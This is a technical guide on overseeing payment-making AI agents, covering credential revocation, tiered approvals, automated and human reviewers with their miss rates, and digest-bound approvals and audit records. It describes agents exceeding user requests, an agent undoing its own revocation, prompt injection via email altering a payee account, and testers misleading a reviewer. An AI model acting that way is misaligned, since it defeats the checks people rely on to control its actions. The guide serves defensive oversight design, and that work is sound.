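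| The model provider | New output from its model | All credentials, calls the harness has already queued, and the agent itself if it can switch to another model |

The bank can act fastest, since it can refuse the next request even if the token permits it. But it may not know that anything is wrong until the company tells it.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft and not yet a standard, describes how a security tool or identity provider can ask another company's authorization server to revoke everything it has issued for a named user. The server must cancel the user's refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, and make the user log in again before it issues more. It should also cancel access tokens, though this may be technically impossible. A success response means only that the process has begun. Confirmation that it has finished comes in a separate notice,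 which servers don't have to offer.

An attacker who can send such requests can log users out everywhere. Parecki therefore recommends a credential that can only request revocations.

### Preventing the agent from renewing its access

Revoking an access token does little if the agent's software can use a refresh token to get another one a second later, without asking the clerk. Under the 2013 standard, a server that revokes a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token intact, so a security team should start by revoking the refresh token or the grant itself.

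An agent that works on its own behalf may not need a refresh token, because it can log in again with its own credential. To cut it off, the security team has to disable the agent's account and stop the provisioning service from renewing its credential. The agent must have no right to re-enable the account, create keys or approve its own grant. Otherwise it could undo the revocation, perhaps because it treats the lost access as a fault to repair, as the agent at PocketOS treated its credential mismatch. Requiring the clerk to log in again doesn't help if the agent has the clerk's password or can read reset links in the mailbox. After revoking a credential, the team also has to look for new keys, accounts and roles that the agent created while it had access.

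Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, make revocation harder. If a sub-agent uses its parent's token, one revocation stops both, but the services' logs don't show which of them acted. If the sub-agent has exchanged that token for its own, the new token may keep working after the parent's is revoked. The bank's authorization server may have issued the new token, in which case the company's server can't cancel it. The operator therefore needs a list of which agent started which and what tokens each received. Gaps in that list are less serious if sub-agents' tokens last only a few minutes.

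### Live sessions and unfinished work

Some services check a credential when a session opens and seldom recheck it. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session. Microsoft describes a similar delay when several people edit a document together, where someone who has lost access may be able to continue until they close the document or the app. The security team therefore has to end open sessions and stop the harness as well as revoke the tokens.

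Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can itself cause damage. If the team cuts the agent's access after it has paid the 18,400 euros but before it has entered the payment in the books, the agent will find an open invoice on its next run and may pay it again. The bank can prevent this by refusing a second payment with the same reference number, but somebody still has to correct the books.

The operator can withdraw the agent's permission to make payments but still let it read the books and finish its report. Kasselman and colleagues list reducing privileges as one possible response to a warning. A partial withdrawal is reasonable if the agent has only made a mistake. If it may be following an attacker's instructions, letting it read is dangerous too, and the team should revoke all its access.

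False alarms also cause delays. After an administrator re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Replacing a shared key can stop every other program that uses it, so the operator needs to know in advance which ones do. For an agent that makes payments, stopping first is still better, since staff can repair an incomplete entry in the books more easily than they can recover money from a stranger.

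### Access left open after a task

Most agents finish their work without an emergency, but somebody still has to remember to remove their access. In the Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule or wait for an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools.

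In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March, Delinea (2026) found that 59% of organisations reported having no workable alternative to permanent privileged access for software accounts and AI agents. Delinea sells products that control such access, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The figures are self-reported, and the 42% of organisations without automatic removal may include some that reliably remove access by hand.

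Deleting an agent from its platform's dashboard doesn't remove its access elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from the compliance vendor Sprinto, points to tokens that an agent shares with other automations. Nobody can say which of a shared token's permissions belonged to the retired agent, so the token tends to stay. The agent may also have scheduled a job for next week or handed half a task to another agent. Before shutting the agent down, somebody has to find this work and sort it by whether it is reversible, because a payment already sent for processing takes longer to deal with than a draft.

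Other systems may depend on the agent without anyone planning it. In the article's example, an agent keeps a customer record up to date, and a renewal system reads that record every Monday. After the agent is gone, the renewal system sends a quote based on old data.

The article proposes recording two times for every retired agent: when the operator disabled its identity, and when anything last acted under that identity. If the second time is later, something is still using the agent's access. The operator can find this out only from the services that received the calls, and should also test the old credentials there. Somebody has to be responsible for these checks. In a survey of 1,000 finance leaders in October, Delinea found that a "sizable share" of organisations had agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left. The article therefore recommends giving each agent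 a named owner and a review date on its first day.

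## Who decides whether an action may go ahead

Revocation limits the damage after an agent has started to misbehave, whereas an approval step lets somebody refuse the payment of 18,400 euros before it is made.

### Policy, decision and enforcement

An approval involves three roles:

- Someone writes the policy. For example, the finance director decides that payments over 5,000 euros need the accounts manager's consent.
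- A person or a program applies the policy to a particular request and answers yes or no.
- Some component blocks the request until the answer arrives. In the invoice example this is the gateway.

An operator can change one role without changing the others. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting for the coding agent Codex in which a second agent, instead of a person, answers approval requests. The sandbox and the approval policy stay the same.

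More than one party may write the policy. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model approves or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company supplies this model's instructions, and the operator can edit the parts that set which systems are trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to make. An operator who edits nothing adopts more than twenty blocking rules written by Anthropic.

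Many written policies lack a control that blocks violations. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had put in instruction files for Claude Code. Claude Code had a matching built-in control for an estimated 16.6% of the rules, and for only 6.9% of those about authorization or approval. The true shares are probably lower, because the classifier used for these estimates often counted a control that covered only part of a rule.

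The agent should hold none of the three roles. If it can edit the policy, approve its own request or reach the bank without going through the gateway, requiring approval gives no protection.

### Possible deciders

| Decider | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Amounts over a limit, unknown accounts, forbidden operations | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
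| Automated reviewer | Actions that go beyond the user's request, including kinds that no rule names | Misread consent; problems that show only in facts it doesn't receive |
| The user | Actions that the user never wanted | Requests the user doesn't understand or has stopped reading; the user's own mistakes or fraud |
| A second person | The user's mistakes or fraud | Errors that both people share |
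| Specialist team | Legal, technical or fraud problems that a clerk wouldn't recognise | What the clerk actually wanted; urgent cases that wait in its queue |

A clerk who believes the forged note saying that the packaging supplier has changed banks will approve the payment. An automated reviewer that compares the payment with the clerk's request will find that they match. The manager will catch the fraud only by checking the account number against a source other than the invoice, and a fraud team would probably phone the supplier. The cheapest protection is still the list of confirmed accounts, although it would not stop a forged invoice that named an account on the list.

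### Sorting actions into tiers

Nobody can review everything, so the operator needs a rule that decides which requests reach a reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers, which the gateway enforces:

| Tier | What happens | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The action runs | Searching the mailbox |
| Notify | The action runs and a person receives a report | Paying 18 euros to a confirmed supplier |
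| Approve | The action waits for a person | Paying 18,400 euros, or adding a supplier's new bank account |

The tests for a consequential action can supply the criteria. The middle tier helps only if someone reads the reports in time to undo or correct what the agent did. UT Austin's slides divide the top tier further. One person approves an email or a deployment, while deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

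A language model could do the sorting, but the text that misleads the agent might also mislead the model. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore leaves the final decision to fixed rules and treats a model's assessment as optional. Models also sort inconsistently. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested one that labelled tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. When the study simulated a ban on each category of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Five of ten difficult tools received different action labels on different runs.

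Fixed rules make mistakes too. In *SafeClaw-R* (2026), rules for Google Workspace wrongly stopped 7 of 205 harmless actions, or 3.4%. Some of these rules treated adding a tab to a spreadsheet like overwriting a large part of it.

### The review load

Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only 1% of them, or 100 actions, would take about 3.3 hours.

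An example from OpenAI shows how several filters can reduce the number of requests people must review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes, as an illustrative snapshot, 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three went to the user. At two minutes per request, people would have spent 24 hours reviewing all 720, compared with six minutes for the three that reached them.

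The saving is worth having only if the right requests reach the reviewer. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. A random sample of 1% would contain one of them about every five days. A good sorting rule does much better, but its errors combine with the reviewer's:

share stopped = share of harmful actions sent to review × share of those that the reviewer refuses

If the rule sends 90% of the harmful actions to review and the reviewer refuses 60% of those, the operator stops 54%, or about 11 of the 20. Of the other nine, two run without review and seven with a person's approval.

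False alarms use up the time that the rule was supposed to save. At the false-alarm rate in *SafeClaw-R*, 10,000 harmless actions would lead to about 340 unnecessary reviews, which would take more than 11 hours to read.

### Harmless steps that add up

A sorting rule applied to one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. If the agent pays the packaging supplier in four instalments of 4,600 euros, each payment is below the 5,000-euro limit. To detect the 18,400-euro total, the gateway has to add up what each supplier receives over a day or a week.

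A running total doesn't help when the steps are of different kinds. An agent might change a supplier's bank details on Monday and pay a routine invoice on Friday. Each step seems harmless alone, because the change is easy to reverse and the invoice is from a known supplier. But if the new details are wrong, the two steps together send money to a stranger, so the change of bank details has to be in the approval tier even though it moves no money itself.

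*SEAM* (2026) tested whether a last-minute question can catch such cases. It used agents that operate websites, on tasks where recognizing the harm required information from several screens. Each agent was restored to the moment before the final confirmation and asked whether to submit. The question reduced harmful confirmations from 91.8% to 86.4% in one configuration and from 75.9% to 64.4% in another. The reduction was 17 to 27 percentage points when the fact that revealed the harm was on the page under review, but asking made little difference when the agent had read that fact earlier in an email.

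Those agents were judging their own work. People might do better, but the approval request needs to show them relevant earlier steps, such as "bank details changed four days ago". A manager who receives only the final payment form cannot connect it with Monday's correction.

### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. A careful reviewer would also accept 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Testing whether they notice bad requests requires deliberately adding some to the prompts they review.

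Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command from an AI agent. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

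The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a single-author study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The prompts were few and written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, whereas a developer who has approved fifty harmless commands has much less reason to expect a bad one.

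Even so, these participants spent only about eight seconds on each action. An operator should therefore allow the two minutes used in the calculation above, though people left to themselves may take far less.

Another group in the same study received prompts only for the ten actions that a model had not already allowed. All seven cases of overreach were among them, and participants blocked 53.9%. This group was no stricter than the one that saw every action, even though knowing that a machine had singled out the requests might have made people more suspicious. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, could explain this. The study didn't test that explanation, and with 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the small gap could be due to chance.

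Developers' own accounts fit the experiments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and asked another 107 about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

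Many people respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

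An operator can fix the second problem by describing the action's effects. The manager learns more from "Pay 18,400 euros to an account first used today" than from a function name and its arguments.

### Automated reviewers

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so a tired person checking after auto mode would have added almost nothing.

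Other tests give very different results:

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast first stage only (Anthropic) | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks (Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 70.3% | 31.9% |

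The first two rows show that fewer misses come with more false alarms. The fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would raise 850 false alarms and the full system 40, but the full system misses more harmful actions. Its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. OpenAI measured misses on synthetic cases, and the 0.9% is the share of requests that Auto-review refused although users had approved them.

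Ji and colleagues wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Their rates in the table cover only the 160 actions that reached the reviewer. Another 93 did not reach it because auto mode's sorting rule lets agents edit project files without review. With those included, the system missed 81.0% of the harmful actions. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and its tasks were harder than ordinary work. But people often give vague instructions, so the result still matters for anyone who relies on an automated reviewer.

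Anthropic found a similar weakness when it examined actions its own reviewer had wrongly allowed. In most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistakenly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the work's history.

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions in a malicious email can't reach the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer also lacks relevant facts, such as the note about the new bank in the invoice example.

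AWS, by contrast, recommends showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning. This can help a manager find a misunderstanding, but it may also persuade her of something false. The request should show data from the bank and the books first and label the reasoning as the agent's own explanation.

By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This fits with the poor result for human review if the automated reviewer handles routine requests and people receive only the few that matter. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee, and report that testers misled it.

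### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties means that no single person can both start and complete a sensitive transaction. For example, a clerk enters an invoice and a manager releases the payment. Companies used this control against fraud and error long before they had AI agents.

An agent can undermine this arrangement without anyone intending it. If it acts for both the clerk and the manager, even on different days, it may be able to enter a payment and also release it. The authorization server should therefore refuse to give one agent both permissions, and approval should come through a login that no agent can use.

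Using a second agent as the reviewer is a weaker way to separate the work. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer has only one job. But two agents running on similar models may misread a vague request in the same way, and one vendor's error could affect both.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that both reviewers check. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they may do worse, because each may rely on the other. The operator can give them different checks, such as having the clerk confirm that the goods arrived and the manager confirm the account number with the supplier.

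Two-person approval takes twice the reviewing time, plus the wait for the slower person. It makes sense for deleting a production database or adding a new payee, but not for every invoice.

### When no reviewer answers

The person who must approve an action may be unavailable when the request arrives. UT Austin's slides state that an operator's unavailability must never count as permission. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second or more senior reviewer. If nobody answers, the system should normally block the action.

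Auto mode sends the decision to a person after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run instead.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. Paying an invoice late may incur a fee, and a compromised server may allow more damage while an agent waits for approval to shut it down. The operator should decide on such cases in advance, either by permitting the protective action without approval or by creating an emergency procedure. UT Austin's slides call such a procedure a break-glass path and require stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

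For a reversible action, it can be reasonable to treat the user's silence as approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown before the action runs, during which the user can cancel it. This would suit filing an email, but not the payment to the packaging supplier.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These duties do not apply yet. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers probably would not.

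The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

None of this creates a general duty to approve each action. The closest requirement in the article applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

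For other high-risk systems, an operator could combine tiers, automated review and a stop control. An operator that relied on a confirmation button alone would have a weak claim to effective oversight if the people who press it catch only one dangerous request in seven, although the article sets no minimum catch rate.

### Each action or a bounded batch

Suppose the agent has 40 invoices to pay on Friday. The manager could approve each payment or the whole list, with its accounts, amounts and total.

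The argument for approving actions one at a time is that people judge better when they see the particular action. In the simulated day, a third group set standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided every time. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. The study doesn't establish why they were more lenient than the group that decided every time.

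One argument for approving actions in batches is approval fatigue. Another is Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. People seem to examine plans more closely, although they may reject many of them for reasons of taste rather than safety.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a model that places intermediate checkpoints in a task by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The calculation assumes that the work can be redone, so an irreversible payment needs a checkpoint before it even if the model would place one later.

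The two sides often mean different things by a batch, which can be a fixed list of 40 invoices or a rule that allows all spending, including payments nobody has thought of yet. The poor result for standing rules is evidence against broad rules like the second. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if they name a specific command, resource or range of arguments and somebody can revoke them. It rejects approvals that cover every future operation of a given type.

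None of these studies compared an itemised batch with single approvals. With a long list, the manager may read the first ten lines and skim the rest. A sensible arrangement would group the invoices that match an order and a confirmed account into one list for her to approve, and show her the others one at a time. The packaging supplier's invoice would then be a separate request because it gives a new bank account.

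## Tying an approval to one exact action, and recording it outside the agent

Suppose the manager phones the packaging supplier, confirms that it has changed banks, and approves the payment. If the company's system records only that she approved "paying the packaging supplier", the agent could still use another account, send more than 18,400 euros or pay twice, and she would appear to have agreed each time. UT Austin's slides state the rule for preventing this: "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." Her approval therefore has to apply to the exact contents of one payment.

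### From a prepared payment to a single execution

The main tool is a digest, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different payments with the same one. Adapted to the invoice, the sequence in the slides runs as follows:

| Step | Invoice example | What it prevents |
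|---|---|---|
| Prepare the action | The agent works out the account, amount and date but sends nothing to the bank | Vague consent, where the manager agrees to a goal and the agent fills in the details later |
| Fix the arguments | The gateway stores its own copy of the payment | Edits by the agent during the review |
| Compute a digest | The gateway computes it from the stored copy | A swapped recipient or amount |
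| Show the arguments | The manager sees the stored copy on her screen | Approval of one payment and execution of another |
| Record the approval | The authorization server stores the digest, the manager's name, an expiry time and a random number | A claim of approval that nobody can check |
| Recheck | The gateway computes the digest again and looks up whether the invoice is still unpaid | A changed target between approval and execution |
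| Execute once | The gateway marks the random number as used, sends the payment and stores the bank's confirmation | Reuse of an old approval |

The agent carries out only the first step. If it also computed the digest and drew the manager's screen, it could show her one payment and submit another with a valid digest.

### Changing the account number

For the packaging supplier, the digest could cover these fields, shortened here:

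```
operation:       create-payment
from_account:    ending 0092
payee:           packaging supplier
payee_account:   ending 4471
amount:          18400.00
currency:        EUR
invoice:         2026-118
invoice_sha256:  7d10...
pay_on:          Friday
preconditions:   invoice unpaid, supplier record version 12
```

The field `invoice_sha256` is itself a digest of the invoice file, so nobody can replace the document the manager read without changing the digest. The preconditions are facts that must still hold when the payment is sent.

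Suppose the manager approves this payment, and a faulty tool or an instruction hidden in an email then changes the account number. Before paying, the gateway compares two digests (the values are invented):

```
approved digest:  3fa9...   account ending 4471
current digest:   b07e...   account ending 8820
result:           no match, payment refused
```

The gateway doesn't have to determine which account is right or who changed it. If somebody still wants the changed payment, the manager receives a new request.

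Two programs may write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, which would produce different digests for the same payment. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a protocol for online shopping, solves this by requiring one standard way of writing the data before anyone signs it. This matters because several systems may handle an approval, and somebody may have to verify it months later.

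The comparison detects changes only to the fields in the digest. If the digest covered the invoice number and amount but not the account, the swap would go unnoticed. The comparison also can't detect a fraudster's account that was in the payment from the start, because the two digests would match.

### Changes between approval and execution

A payment can become wrong even if none of its fields change. Suppose the manager approves it at 10:00 and a colleague pays the same invoice by hand at 10:05. At 10:10 the digest still matches, so the gateway has to check the books again to find that the invoice has already been paid.

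A payment should contain the account number itself. If it refers to "the account on file for supplier 212", somebody can edit the supplier's record and redirect the money without changing the digest. UT Austin's example of publishing a quiz for one student includes a recheck of the actual list of recipients for this reason.

If a check fails, the slides require the system to stop and prepare a new action, which needs its own approval. The manager should receive the reason, the current state and a proposed replacement, so that she can decide without starting again.

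In the slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes and its random number works only once, to prevent replay. If the manager approves a payment on Wednesday for Friday, the approval has to last longer, which makes the recheck more important.

A lost connection is harder to handle because the gateway may have marked the number as used and sent the payment, but received no answer from the bank. A fresh approval could then lead to a second payment, so the gateway should first use that reference number to check the payment's status with the bank.

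### Why a click in the agent's window is weak evidence

A harness displays the confirmation window, receives the click and writes the log entry. A faulty harness could display 18,400 euros and send 81,400, or log a click that nobody made. An agent that can operate the manager's browser might press the button itself. Zhao concludes more generally that if only the agent and the team running it recorded an approval, no sound test can confirm it, because the same records could exist without any approval.

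This is why the rule requires a confirmation to be linked to a grant. Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to respond to the user's click by sending a request to the authorization server, which makes the final decision, before it uses the protected service. A grant number in the agent's log isn't proof either, since the agent's side wrote that entry too, so somebody has to find the grant in the server's own records.

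The rule doesn't require the grant to be limited to one payment. Zhao proposes a stricter version that would tie each approval to the exact arguments. For now, an operator who wants this has to put the amount and account, or their digest, into the grant.

### Approval on a separate device

Kasselman and colleagues suggest obtaining such a grant through a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent requests approval from the authorization server, which contacts the manager separately, for instance through an authenticator app on her phone. She approves or refuses there, and the agent never receives her login details. The server can also independently require her explicit confirmation of a request.

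A separate device helps only if the agent can't approve the request itself, for instance by opening a link in the mailbox. The phone also has to display the payee, account and amount. A message such as "accounts-agent requests access" would make the consent vague again. The draft doesn't specify what the notification must show.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA, which starts with a request from the client (here the agent), "doesn't map well" to confirmations in the middle of a task. In the invoice example, the agent may have read the mailbox and updated the books before the gateway flags the payment as needing the manager's approval. The draft doesn't define how to pause the task, contact her and continue. According to Zhao, the working group's September version still listed this as possibly needing further design work.

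An operator can avoid part of the problem by letting the gateway keep the prepared payment. The agent can then finish its other work, and the gateway pays once the manager approves and the recheck succeeds. The agent still needs the outcome before it marks the invoice as paid.

### The precedent in EU payment rules

Banks in the EU already have to connect approvals with particular payments. The requirement, called dynamic linking, is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It applies when a customer has to prove their identity with strong authentication for a remote electronic payment. Article 5, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets out these conditions:

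- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee.

If somebody changes the payee after the customer has approved, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank isn't allowed to accept it. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods. The EU's banking authority, the EBA, adds that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

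These rules remain in force for now. The regulation supplements PSD2, the second Payment Services Directive, and the Commission amended it in 2022 and 2023. A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace the directive's rules for payments. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the expected start for most provisions. Operators will need to check what the final text requires for linking.

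Dynamic linking, like the digest, doesn't verify that the payee was right in the first place. Checking the payee's name against the account can help. According to The Paypers, euro-area providers have had to offer this check for euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes plans to extend such checks to other credit transfers. A fraudster with an account in a similar name might still pass the check.

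### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to purchases by agents. Its central document is a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay for. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes the current version, 0.2, as a pre-release, so its details may change.

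Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which contains the goods and the price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent assembles a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both refer to the signed checkout by its digest.
3. A separate screen, the "trusted surface", shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signature. This component must use fixed code and no language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.
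4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it created.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts that refer to the mandates.

UCP also requires the merchant to confirm that the goods and totals still match the current session. If the mandate belongs to a different checkout, the merchant can reject it with a specific error code.

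When the user is absent, AP2 uses an open mandate, which sets limits before anyone has chosen the goods. This mandate is tied to the agent's key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the merchant and payment companies compare that purchase with the user's limits.

To prevent several purchases under one open mandate, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another purchase until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule only works if the agent follows it, so the payment company should keep its own list of used mandates.

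The value of a signature also depends on who holds the key. UCP lets either the user's wallet sign with a key linked to a payment credential from a bank or card network, or a shopping platform sign with its own key. In the second case, the merchant trusts that the user consented, and the platform must obtain that consent through a channel with fixed code. But if the same company runs the agent, the merchant depends on that company's word, much as it would with a click in the agent's window.

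### Bounded batch grants

The manager can approve the 40 invoices due on Friday as a list, without approving an open-ended goal. A bounded batch grant lists every account, amount and invoice number, expires at a set time, and allows each listed payment only once. Anyone checking later can match each payment to its line in the grant. Zhao's model policy for emails likewise lets one grant list several documents for one recipient.

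EU payment rules also provide a precedent for approving batches. The EBA explains that the authentication for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. A question submitted to the EBA raised the concern that a batch file could contain thousands of account numbers. A digest avoids this problem because it is the same length for one payment or thousands.

A grant that fixes only the total and the payees still lets someone change how much each payee receives. Suppose a batch pays 18,400 euros to the packaging supplier and 400 euros to a cleaning firm. If somebody switches the two amounts, the payees and the total of 18,800 euros stay the same, but the cleaning firm receives 18,000 euros too much. A company's own grant should fix the amount for each payee.

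A grant can also set limits instead of a list, for example 500 euros per payment to any confirmed supplier until Friday. Without a limit on the total, the agent could move 100,000 euros in 200 such payments. A total limit of 2,000 euros caps the possible loss, as long as the gateway keeps a running total and the agent can't obtain a second grant.

The gateway can compute a separate digest for each line of the list, so that if one invoice changes after approval, it stops that payment and lets the other 39 go ahead. A single digest for the whole list would block all 40 payments.

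### What the decision record should hold

The minimum fields that Kasselman and colleagues set for audit logs include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects entries in different logs. Zhao points out that these fields leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the authorization server allowed the accounts agent to create a payment, but not the amount or the recipient. It could also identify the clerk the agent acted for but not the manager who approved the payment.

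A fuller record for the invoice would contain the following:

| Contents | Invoice example | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Agent, clerk, time, identifier | Gateway |
| Exact arguments and their digest | 18,400 euros to the account ending 4471 | Gateway |
| Policy and version | Payments to new accounts need the manager | Gateway |
| Approval | Manager's account, login method, digest, time, expiry, random number | Authorization server |
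| What the approver saw | Text of the request on her phone | Approval service |
| Recheck | Digest matches, invoice still unpaid | Gateway |
| Outcome | Bank's payment number and final status | Bank, with a copy at the gateway |

The gateway has to store the arguments as well as the digest, because nobody can read the amount from a digest. But a digest doesn't always keep the data secret, because someone who knows most of the fields could try likely amounts and accounts until a combination produces the same digest. AP2 guards against this by requiring a signature with a random element inside the data, and an operator can get the same protection by adding a long random number to the fields.

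The agent and its harness may keep copies of the records, but they must not be able to write or change the originals. Kasselman and colleagues also require tamper-evident logs and advise storing a token's identifier or digest rather than the token itself. In AP2, the merchant can keep the checkout mandate and the payment companies can keep the payment mandate, so the evidence can survive even if the agent's copy is lost.

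Even a complete record shows only that somebody using the manager's account approved these arguments. AP2 treats its verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", which overstates what they show about the user. A signature can establish which data the user's key signed, but the manager may have approved out of habit after fifty earlier prompts. Zhao lists the approver's understanding and legal responsibility as matters such records can't settle. The company could ask her to note how she confirmed the supplier's new account, for example by calling a number from an old contract. An auditor could compare that note with the phone records, which would show that she made the call but not what the supplier told her.

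## What the record contains, and how later changes are exposed

Suppose the packaging supplier writes months later that it never received its 18,400 euros. By then the clerk has forgotten the invoice, so the company has to rely on the entries the gateway and the authorization server made at the time. Those entries can settle the matter only if they contain the right details and nobody has changed them since.

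### Minimum audit fields

Kasselman and colleagues require every deployment to keep durable audit logs of its authorization decisions. Their minimum has seven items, filled in here for the invoice:

| Required item | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent | accounts-agent |
| Person or system it acts for, if any | clerk-17 |
| Resource or tool | bank-payments |
| Action requested and decision | create-payment, allowed |
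| Time and an identifier that connects entries | 10:10, request 6031 |
| Security assessment that influenced the decision | Agent runs the approved software version |
| Revocations and other remedies, with their cause | None |

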